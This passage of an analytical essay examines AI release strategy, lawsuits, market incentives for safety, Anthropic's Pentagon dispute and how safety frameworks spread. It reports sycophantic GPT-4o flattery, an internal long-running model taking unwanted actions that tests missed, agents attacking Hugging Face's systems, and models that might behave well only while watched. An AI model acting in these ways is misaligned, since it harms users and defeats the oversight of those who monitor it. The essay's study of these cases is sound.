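OpenAI also seems to have edited the disputed passage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted a version in which OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2 and the caution was "disproportionate". The page now has "initially didn't release" and "outsized" instead. The first change makes the passage more accurate. OpenAI does not appear to have explained either change.

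Brundage has the better evidence about the history. But the harm that too much or too little caution could do matters more to the burden of proof than who was right about GPT-2. Too much caution meant that researchers waited nine months for a text generator of modest ability. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the worry looks silly only in hindsight, and that OpenAI released the model in steps to test that worry while it could still stop.

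### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022 and ran it on its own systems, so the company could change it or switch it off. ChatGPT was also a modest technical advance. OpenAI had already moved from the first version of GPT-3 to InstructGPT, a version trained to be easier to steer, and described ChatGPT as part of the same shift.

According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026), the chatbot's launch set off the explosion of interest in AI. Mowshowitz calls the launch a starting gun for spending on language models and says it brought OpenAI capital and attention and helped turn it into a product company. OpenAI could not have reversed any of these effects by withdrawing the chatbot.

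OpenAI has called the launch a "Rorschach test", meaning that people judged it by what they already believed. Those who expected AI to advance in jumps thought it harmful, and those who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn. Mowshowitz objects that its main effects had little to do with whether progress is gradual. He seems right, because a product can draw money and rivals into a field whether the technology advances gradually or in jumps.

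So a release that adds little capability can still affect society a great deal, and a company that measures only capability will misjudge that effect. ChatGPT let millions of people see for themselves what language models could do, which is part of what OpenAI means by adaptation. But it also drew in competitors, which may have left everyone less time to adapt to what came next.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

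The clearest case of OpenAI finding and fixing a failure after release comes from April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable. The company began the update on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

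This was fast, and OpenAI was unusually open about it. Willison (2025) found the company's first explanation thin but compared the second to a good report on a computer outage. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch. It also learned that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, which laboratory tests would not have shown.

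But OpenAI had some warning before the launch. Expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but had no specific test for it before release. The new version did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns, and later said this was the wrong decision.

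The trial was itself a small release, and its results were misleading. People often like flattery, so the measure that OpenAI relied on improved as the model's behaviour got worse. The training had a similar weakness. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. A company that learns from its customers first learns what pleases them, so it needs another measure to find out whether the product is good for them.

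People were exposed to the new model only briefly, and OpenAI could restore the old one within about a day, but it could not undo anything people had done on the new model's advice. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, and it concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", which is awkward for a policy that depends on small steps.

### A long-running model used inside the company

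OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case with far fewer users, in which the company gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for long periods. The model took unwanted actions of kinds that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, and began monitoring whole courses of action instead of single steps. It then restored limited access.

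OpenAI tested the new monitoring by recreating a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It reported no serious failures in the several weeks since access resumed. Outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was, because OpenAI published no detection rates and warned that the model might not repeat its misbehaviour when a situation was replayed.

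This case is a better example of the method than GPT-4o. OpenAI could see what the model was doing, few people were using it, and the company stopped when it found problems. Even so, at least one unwanted action had effects outside OpenAI before staff could reverse it.

It also shows that a company can learn from use without selling anything. Mowshowitz distinguishes open from closed iterative deployment, and thinks a company can responsibly be far more aggressive with the closed kind because it has better options when something goes wrong. Sales still contribute indirectly by paying for the model and the people who monitor it. But limited internal use is slow to expose rare failures. If staff used a model 5,000 times a day, a failure that occurs once in a million uses would take 200 days on average to appear. With many more users, a public release would expose the failure much sooner, but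 the public would be harmed by it.

Keeping a model inside the company does not necessarily keep the harm there, and a developer cannot learn from monitoring about failures that the monitoring misses. In the same month, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company found out only when Hugging Face told it days later.

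### When the next model is very different

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases systems often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI could always do this, because some of its systems might differ greatly from anything it had released before. He was not quite convinced by OpenAI's argument that one system would have much the same impact as the next.

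Mowshowitz thinks several such jumps have already happened, plausibly including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 (OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering). He is more worried about future jumps. A model might become capable enough to defeat the safety methods that worked on its predecessors, and the same gain in capability would make that failure more dangerous. Experience from earlier releases would be least useful for such a model.

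A model that behaved well only while it was weak or closely watched would be worse still. Each release would go smoothly and make the developer more confident, but the record would be misleading throughout. Iterative deployment alone can't solve this problem. The developer would also need a way to check what the model was aiming at without relying on its past behavior.

OpenAI had conceded part of this before Trager spoke, writing in the 2025 text that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also wrote that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools and technologies that the AI had developed but not the AI itself. The company has also proposed capability limits. These are sensible fallbacks, but someone has to decide when to use them without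 the evidence that wide release would have supplied.

The forecast of steady progress is also hard to reconcile with recursive self-improvement. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. In September 2026 it acknowledged that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to an aligned version of full recursive self-improvement, as Fortune (2026) reported. If each generation of models helps to build the next one faster, the steps may get larger and come closer together.

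Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment is worthwhile only if the company uses it partly to find out when to stop. In the two cases OpenAI has described in most detail, GPT-4o and the long-running model, it stopped a particular version, fixed or replaced it, and carried on. Neither case shows whether OpenAI would hold back a whole level of capability that customers wanted and that it could not fix.

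### How Anthropic and Google release models

Neither Anthropic nor Google relies as heavily on release as a safety measure. Anthropic held back its first version of Claude in 2022. Before ChatGPT appeared, Google had built a conversational model called LaMDA but had offered the public only a limited demonstration. It launched its chatbot, Bard, a few months after ChatGPT.

By OpenAI's reasoning, both companies lost months of lessons. But much of what ChatGPT's users discovered was public, and OpenAI has published some of the rest. A company that waits can learn from one that releases early, though it will still miss lessons specific to its own model. If lessons spread this easily, the field needs some company to release models early, but not every company.

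Anthropic again delayed a general release in 2026, this time of its Mythos model. Hassabis has proposed a standards body that would add outside checks before models reach the public. In practice, all three companies test models before release and keep correcting them afterward. They differ mainly in how many problems they expect the public to find.

If OpenAI is right that companies learn things from releasing a model that they cannot learn from testing it beforehand, a large share of serious failures should come to light only after release, and that share should fall from one model to the next as the tests improve. None of the three companies appears to have published the counts needed to check this.

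### Who bears the cost of the lessons

The failures OpenAI learns from after releasing a model affect other people. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, called the company's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and told Nolan that no other industry would be allowed to do it. Private plaintiffs and state governments have since made similar accusations in court.

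Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o prematurely, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Four of the people in these cases had died by suicide, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Faces 7 Lawsuits Claiming ChatGPT Drove People to Suicide, Delusions* (2025). In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company and Altman of putting speed to market and commercial gain ahead of users' safety. The state wants to hold Altman personally liable.

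Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company made false claims about safety. The states say that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of hurrying from one release to the next with too little testing, and they cite its unfulfilled promise of computing power for safety research. Texas sued the same month (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California sued on 16 November, and Campbell (2026), in *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, reported Oregon's suit a day later, which brought the total to at least twelve states.

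Idaho's complaint links the harm directly to sales, contending that OpenAI's revenues "have come at great cost to the public", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). California's case is about testing rather than release. It includes OpenAI's admission to state officials that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. California argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

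OpenAI disputes this account. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, the company told reporters that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers, which include parental controls and reminders to take a break. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that California's suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified.

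OpenAI has some grounds for both replies. The states still have to prove their allegations. Fortune noted that all the incidents in the October suits may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. A defender could say the method worked, since OpenAI saw harm and changed the product. But Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended. ChatGPT also has nearly half of the American market, by the states' own account, so OpenAI would probably face more suits than its rivals even if it were equally careful. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to chatbot makers, including Google and Anthropic as well as OpenAI, to demand better safeguards and testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

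The suits are better evidence about incentives than about OpenAI's guilt. Suppose waiting another month to test a model would cost a company $500 million in sales, while releasing it at once would do $600 million of harm to other people. If the company pays for none of the harm, it gains by releasing early, even though society as a whole loses $100 million. It may learn a lot from the harm, but it will still have released too soon. If courts make it pay for the harm, it has a financial reason to wait.

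That could become a serious reason. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to young users. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the eight states that sued OpenAI in October want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, and some of their demands would restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned. Making a company pay afterward works less well against a catastrophe, which could cost far more than any company has.

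The lawsuits are also part of the adaptation that OpenAI hopes release will allow, and they show how long it takes. Barmann reported that almost four years after ChatGPT's launch, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI bill that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported, and the states were relying on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance.

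## Whether customers reward the safer company

Lawsuits make a company pay for harm long after it happens. Customers could act sooner by refusing to buy from a company they think is careless. If enough of them did, a company that cut precautions would lose sales, so companies would have a reason to behave well even if no law required it.

For customers to reward the safer company, they have to want AI systems that are reliable and hard to misuse, and be able to tell which seller's systems are better. They must then pay that seller more or leave its rivals, so that the rivals have to improve or lose business.

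### How the companies put the argument

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has argued most directly that customers reward the safer company. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she told an audience in December 2025, according to WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. She compared Anthropic's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's crash-test studies. The footage may alarm buyers, but they may be more willing to buy the car if they learn that the maker then improved it. She said businesses that build their daily work around Claude know that it invents fewer facts and produces less harmful content, so they have little reason to go to a competitor that scores lower. In her view, Anthropic's products set something like minimum safety standards for the market.

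The comparison works well for everyday failures, because the person who buys a car usually rides in it. Catastrophic risk is more like a car's danger to pedestrians, which buyers have much less reason to pay extra to reduce.

Her brother Dario adds that some customers are better for safety than others. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*. He said companies that serve consumers tend to make money from attention, which gives them an incentive to make their products addictive. The argument favors Anthropic, which gets most of its revenue from businesses, but it has some support in OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, whose users liked the model's flattery.

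Demis Hassabis has similarly argued that businesses will want guarantees about how AI systems behave. A guarantee is harder to provide than a good record. A company can show that its model made few mistakes last month, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a model will never do a particular thing.

### What business buyers pay for

If the argument is right, buyers should mention safety when they explain their choices, and sellers should lose business after safety failures. The safer seller should also be able to charge more or win a larger share of the market. But a good model is often both safer and more useful, so a sale rarely shows which quality the customer paid for.

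Anthropic's sales appear to fit the prediction. Kahn cites a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures in which Anthropic had about a third of the business market in 2025, compared with 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the survey's reliability. The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own investors that summer are harder to dismiss. Anthropic reported $3.1 billion from its API, the interface through which other businesses build on its models, and OpenAI reported $2.9 billion. Anthropic was ahead even though its rivals' models were considerably cheaper.

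Some buyers did care about safety. Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially those in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. A leak or a wrong answer is expensive in those industries. Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks support the customers' impression.

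Most of the other buyers Kahn interviewed gave different reasons. Figma, which makes design software, chose Claude for one product because it wrote good code. IBM liked how it handled the old programming languages that banks and governments still use. The drug maker Novo Nordisk built a system around Claude that cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from 12 weeks or more to 15 minutes or less. Although Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, it used Claude for spreadsheets and presentations because Claude was better at them. Anthropic's partnership with Amazon, the world's largest cloud provider, also made Claude easy to adopt. Kahn concludes that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did their work better, above all coding, and that most of them would pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy.

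Anthropic's executives don't accept the contrast between safety and performance. Kate Jensen, who heads its business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to follow instructions and not make things up. This is a reasonable use of the word "safe", but it makes almost any improvement in quality a safety feature. Customers' willingness to pay for safety in this sense is therefore not surprising or very reassuring.

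There is less evidence on whether safety failures reduce sales. According to Kahn, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in December 2025, after the sycophantic update to GPT-4o and the lawsuits over it. The total might have been higher without the failure, but the figure doesn't suggest that consumers punished OpenAI much. Business customers may be stricter.

The best test would be a case where the safer choice is less useful to customers. Anthropic created one in 2026 when it held back its Mythos model because it could do damage in cyberattacks. Daniela Amodei described the customers' response in a talk to Stanford business students that McDowell (2026) published. She said safety and business had until recently been "100% in alignment", since businesses are averse to risk, but now there was a tension over timing. Customers would all have loved to use Mythos, and it was uncomfortable to tell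 them to wait while others fixed the security holes it could find.

The argument depends on these risk-averse businesses, yet they wanted the model, probably because most of the danger fell on other people's computers. Anthropic held it back against its customers' wishes. Dario Amodei had admitted a few months earlier that the company found it hard to balance safety with commercial pressure, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

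### Thompson's "safety superpower"

In *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (Stratechery, June 2026), the business analyst Ben Thompson offered another explanation of Anthropic's success. He thinks safety helps Anthropic because it gives the company sincere reasons for decisions that are also good for business.

His main examples come from the launch of Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards that Anthropic released to the public that month. Anthropic announced that it would keep records of all use for 30 days, even for business customers to whom it had promised to keep none. It said it needed the records to stop people from bypassing the safeguards. Thompson points out that records of real use are also extremely valuable for training better models. Anthropic said it would not train on them, but he expects it eventually will if customers do not leave over the change.

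Anthropic also secretly made Fable less effective at helping people build frontier models. The company said it worried that such help might speed up developers with weaker safeguards, who are also its competitors. After objections, Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with an open one. Fable now passes such requests to a weaker model and tells the user.

Thompson believes Anthropic's leaders mean what they say. He compares the company to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users and has often been right. He calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that every such policy "happens to be great for business". He also thinks Anthropic's mission attracts talented researchers, many of them from OpenAI, and he fears the power that such a confident company could acquire.

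This differs from the mechanism Daniela Amodei describes. Fable's customers had not asked Anthropic to keep their data or limit what they could build. If they accepted those terms, it was probably because they wanted the model badly enough, so the commercial advantage came from capability. Thompson's account also makes Anthropic's motives hard to test, because a company that cared only about profit would have made many of the same choices. Telling the difference requires a case where the cautious choice was plainly bad for business, and Anthropic had faced one earlier in the year.

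### The Defense Department's demand

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of their dispute with Anthropic, most of them undisputed. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person in control. Anthropic could not enforce these limits, because it could neither see how the department used Claude nor stop it.

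That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was more about who would decide how Claude could be used than about any planned operation.

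On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, even though the label would have marked it as a danger.

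Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence. The Treasury, the State Department, the health department and others began removing Claude within days. Yet on 4 March, after Hegseth had formally designated the company a risk, the official handling the negotiations emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

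OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater". Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the court record in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Two courts, two answers

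Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws. A federal judge in the Northern District of California blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. The judge also found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

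The appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result on the other designation. According to Clearinghouse, the court refused in April to suspend it, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during an active conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing tasks the department considered necessary.

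The two findings can both be right about the technology, because a company that can't change a deployed model could still train the next one to refuse certain work. Thompson thought Fable's hidden limit proved that Anthropic was able and willing to do something like this, although the limit came months after the designation and the company reversed it.

Thayer (2026), siding with the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company is entitled to criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military faces real uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. This is a good reason for the military to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid a defence contractor to use Claude in its unrelated work.

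Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in November that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

### What the refusal cost

The contract was small for Anthropic. Spread evenly over two years, the full $200 million would have come to $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Hegseth's ban on contractors threatened far more revenue. Anthropic told the California court that, if the full measures stood, it could lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and that its 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

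Some of the damage was immediate. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The Defense Department cancelled its own contracts with Anthropic.

Claude's phone app climbed to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within days of the refusal, though a chart position does not show how many of the new users stayed or paid. Despite any losses from the refusal, Anthropic's total revenue more than tripled between the first quarter of 2026 and the third.

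That growth does not show that customers rewarded the company, because coding tools and new models explain it at least as well, and the California court blocked the most damaging measures after a month. Anthropic still regards the government as a commercial threat. It warns investors in its prospectus that official actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list many possible dangers in such documents, but the government had already acted against Anthropic.

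The refusal probably lost Anthropic money in the government market, and its effect elsewhere is unknown. The case counts against the customer-demand argument because a large, expert customer preferred fewer safety limits and a competitor was ready to take the business the same day. The punishment that followed is evidence of political risk but very weak evidence of what buyers want, because ordinary customers cannot order a company's other clients to leave.

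In April, while the government was still defending the designation in court, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. According to news reports cited in the California ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. A powerful model had brought back a customer that Anthropic lost over its principles. This gives some support to the company's belief that it needs to be at the frontier, since a weaker company might not have survived the same refusal. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* draws a lesson less favourable to Anthropic, that the dispute shows what a company can lose by enforcing safety limits and that growth increasingly puts its mission in conflict with revenue and customers.

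### Disasters that no customer pays to prevent

A business notices when its AI system gives wrong answers. If mistakes cost a firm $1 million a year and a better model would halve that cost, the firm would save $500,000 a year by switching and would be willing to pay part of the savings to the seller.

Suppose a set of safeguards would cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000, making them worth $1 billion a year to the world. If the developer has 300,000 business customers, roughly the number Anthropic reported in 2025, and each pays for an equal share of the work, each share is worth about $3,300 a year to the world. But a typical customer that would bear only a hundred-thousandth of the damage would itself gain about three cents a year from paying.

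The numbers are invented, but the gap would remain with any plausible ones. Each customer would do best to let the others pay. Economists call this a public good problem. Better information would not solve it, because a buyer who understood the risk perfectly would still gain only three cents.

Buyers are also badly informed about safety. Catastrophes are rare, so two companies could both have perfect records for years even if one's model were twice as dangerous as the other's, and customers could not tell the difference. A carmaker can crash a hundred cars to show that its cars are safer, but nobody can run an equivalent test for a catastrophe. A company that wants credit for preventing one also has to keep reminding customers that its product might cause it. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had reassured corporate buyers, but suggested that Dario Amodei's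 constant talk of danger might be part of the company's problem. Nolan noted that Anthropic's own filing lists his reputation among the risks to investors.

A defender can reply that customers unintentionally pay for much of this work. Anthropic uses separate AI models to screen what people ask Claude and what it answers. A bank wants such screening so that nobody can trick its chatbot into revealing company secrets, and the same methods can stop someone from getting instructions for a biological weapon. This overlap may be the best thing about selling to businesses, but it covers only the precautions that customers would want anyway. The company has to pay for the rest, including biology safeguards strict enough to drive some customers away.

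## Changing rivals' behaviour by example

A company that pays for precautions its customers don't want makes only its own models safer. To reduce the danger from the whole industry, it has to get its rivals to take the same precautions, which they have no duty to do. Amodei thinks a company can achieve much of this by setting an example. He compares the influence of example to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and says people underestimate its effects because they are often implicit and decentralised. Such effects are hard to check from outside, but each channel he has in mind should leave some evidence.

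### Recruits

Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down why they preferred Anthropic. If this changes rivals' behaviour, we would expect a rival that loses candidates to soon adopt the practice they named, and its recruiters to start advertising it. We would also expect researchers to move, on balance, towards companies with better practices. Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of them because of such a practice. But people usually give their reasons for declining a job in private, so outsiders mostly see who moved but don't know their reasons.

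Hiring pressure should work better for cheap practices than for expensive ones. Suppose losing a sought-after researcher costs a rival $5 million. If a practice costs $1 million a year, the rival should copy it after the first researcher refuses to work there. If it costs $50 million a year, the rival gains by copying it only if it would otherwise lose more than ten such researchers a year. Hiring pressure could therefore quite easily lead rivals to publish policies and fund research, but have little effect on whether they delay a profitable model.

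Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

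Robinson's departure roughly fits the argument that competition for staff can change rivals' behaviour, since it shows that a company can lose a senior person over safety and feel obliged to answer in public. Coxon's departure is more awkward for Anthropic, because this competition works only if safety-minded people see a real difference between companies, and Coxon judged both irresponsible. If many researchers came to agree, Anthropic would lose its hiring advantage and rivals would have one less reason to match its safety practices.

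If researchers followed Bengio's advice, the channel would weaken further. A researcher who leaves for a university puts no pressure on OpenAI to be more like Anthropic, and their old company loses someone who would have argued for caution from inside. But a general refusal to work for frontier companies would put pressure on all of them, including Anthropic, and they could win people back only by meeting a higher standard than the current best. Two resignations and an appeal are too little evidence to show which effect is larger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% while judging current models low-risk, so even people who are very worried disagree about whether to stay.

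### Customers and the press

Amodei names customers and the media as possible channels for influencing rivals, but gives no example of either. If customers were a channel, one would expect buyers to demand that a company adopt a practice they had seen at a competitor, and the company to do so and cite their demand as the reason. The most explicit customer demand so far came from the Defense Department, which wanted fewer safety limits.

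If example works through the press, reporters should use one company's practice as a standard for judging the others, and the others should then improve. Reporters do make such comparisons. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) compared OpenAI's new scheme for outside evaluators with what Altman had promised two months earlier, and quoted researchers who thought it fell well short. OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. If it does, the press may deserve part of the credit, though nobody can tell yet.

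### Published methods

If published methods change rivals' behaviour, the rivals' researchers should use the methods, report the results and eventually build the methods into products. There is plenty of evidence for the first two steps. Google DeepMind, for example, published work on sparse autoencoders after Anthropic had done much to popularise them.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's reason for the exchange, which was that designing such tests involves more choices than any single team can explore. No regulator appears to have required the exchange, so it is a good example of companies adopting a practice voluntarily, though it involved only those two.

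Commercial success matters less here than in any other channel, since rivals adopt a method because it works, no matter who published it. The cross-tests are a partial exception, because a company needs a model worth testing before it can offer to exchange tests.

### Regulators

A law can require every developer to adopt a practice that one company began voluntarily. One sign that this channel works would be governments requiring things that some company already does. That company's experience should also make it harder for others to call the requirements impossible. This is the only channel that puts much pressure on a developer that doesn't care about its reputation or about losing recruits.

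The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists three state transparency bills that Anthropic backed: SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. California's law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published one before the law existed. According to The Decoder, Amodei now also wants mandatory testing by qualified third parties.

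### Separating example from coincidence

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks share structural features with Anthropic's. Anthropic's example may have influenced them, but Dubach objects that the frameworks may instead have developed in parallel under similar regulatory pressure, which makes the race-to-the-top claim "harder to falsify than it looks".

The important measure is Anthropic's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without Anthropic. A rival might adopt a safety practice three months after Anthropic does. If the rival would have adopted it a month later anyway, Anthropic's example brought one month of extra safety. The effect is much larger if the rival would never have adopted it, but outside observers would see the same events in both cases.

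Some evidence can still separate the explanations:

- **Timing.** Under government pressure, companies should act close to official deadlines and at about the same time as each other. Under imitation, they should follow the leader's date.
- **Stated reasons.** A company gains little by crediting a competitor, so when it does, the admission counts for something.
- **Practices no government requested.** Regulatory pressure is a poor explanation for these, though a shared adviser or a shared scare could still be behind them.
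- **Odd details.** Two teams working separately may both decide to test for dangerous abilities, but they are unlikely to choose the same unusual terms.

Practices can also spread through people who move between companies and advisers who work with more than one. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the same small group of nonprofits evaluates both companies' models. The spread of a practice in this way may not depend on any company's market position.

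In one of the clearest cases of imitation, other developers openly copied OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. OpenAI had hardly anything to sell in 2019, when it released the model, so its example did not depend on commercial success.

### How safety frameworks spread

The main dates are these:

- **July 2023:** Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
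- **19 September 2023:** Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **Late October 2023:** OpenAI announced a preparedness team and said it was writing a policy on dangerous capabilities. In the same week the British government published safety policies that it had requested from leading companies before its summit at Bletchley Park.
- **18 December 2023:** OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework.
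- **17 May 2024:** Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework.
- **21 May 2024:** At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

The order fits Anthropic's story. It went first, OpenAI followed in three months and Google DeepMind in eight.

The dates are also consistent with government pressure having prompted the policies. One of the practices that Britain asked companies about was "responsible capability scaling", which is close to a description of Anthropic's policy. In the week of that request, about five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI said it was writing its own. Google DeepMind published four days before the Seoul announcement, which looks much more like preparation for a summit than a response to Anthropic's policy from the previous September. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company,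 published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline.

The policies' common structure may also have come partly from METR, an adviser that sold no AI. Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it had tested early models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it published its own account of responsible scaling policies a week after Anthropic released its policy.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks differ from Anthropic's more than simple copying would suggest. OpenAI graded models from low to critical in several areas of risk, and said it would release only those that scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind used "critical capability levels" instead, and at first aimed only to have its framework working by early 2025. Both companies seem to have solved a shared problem in their own ways, though they could read Anthropic's framework.

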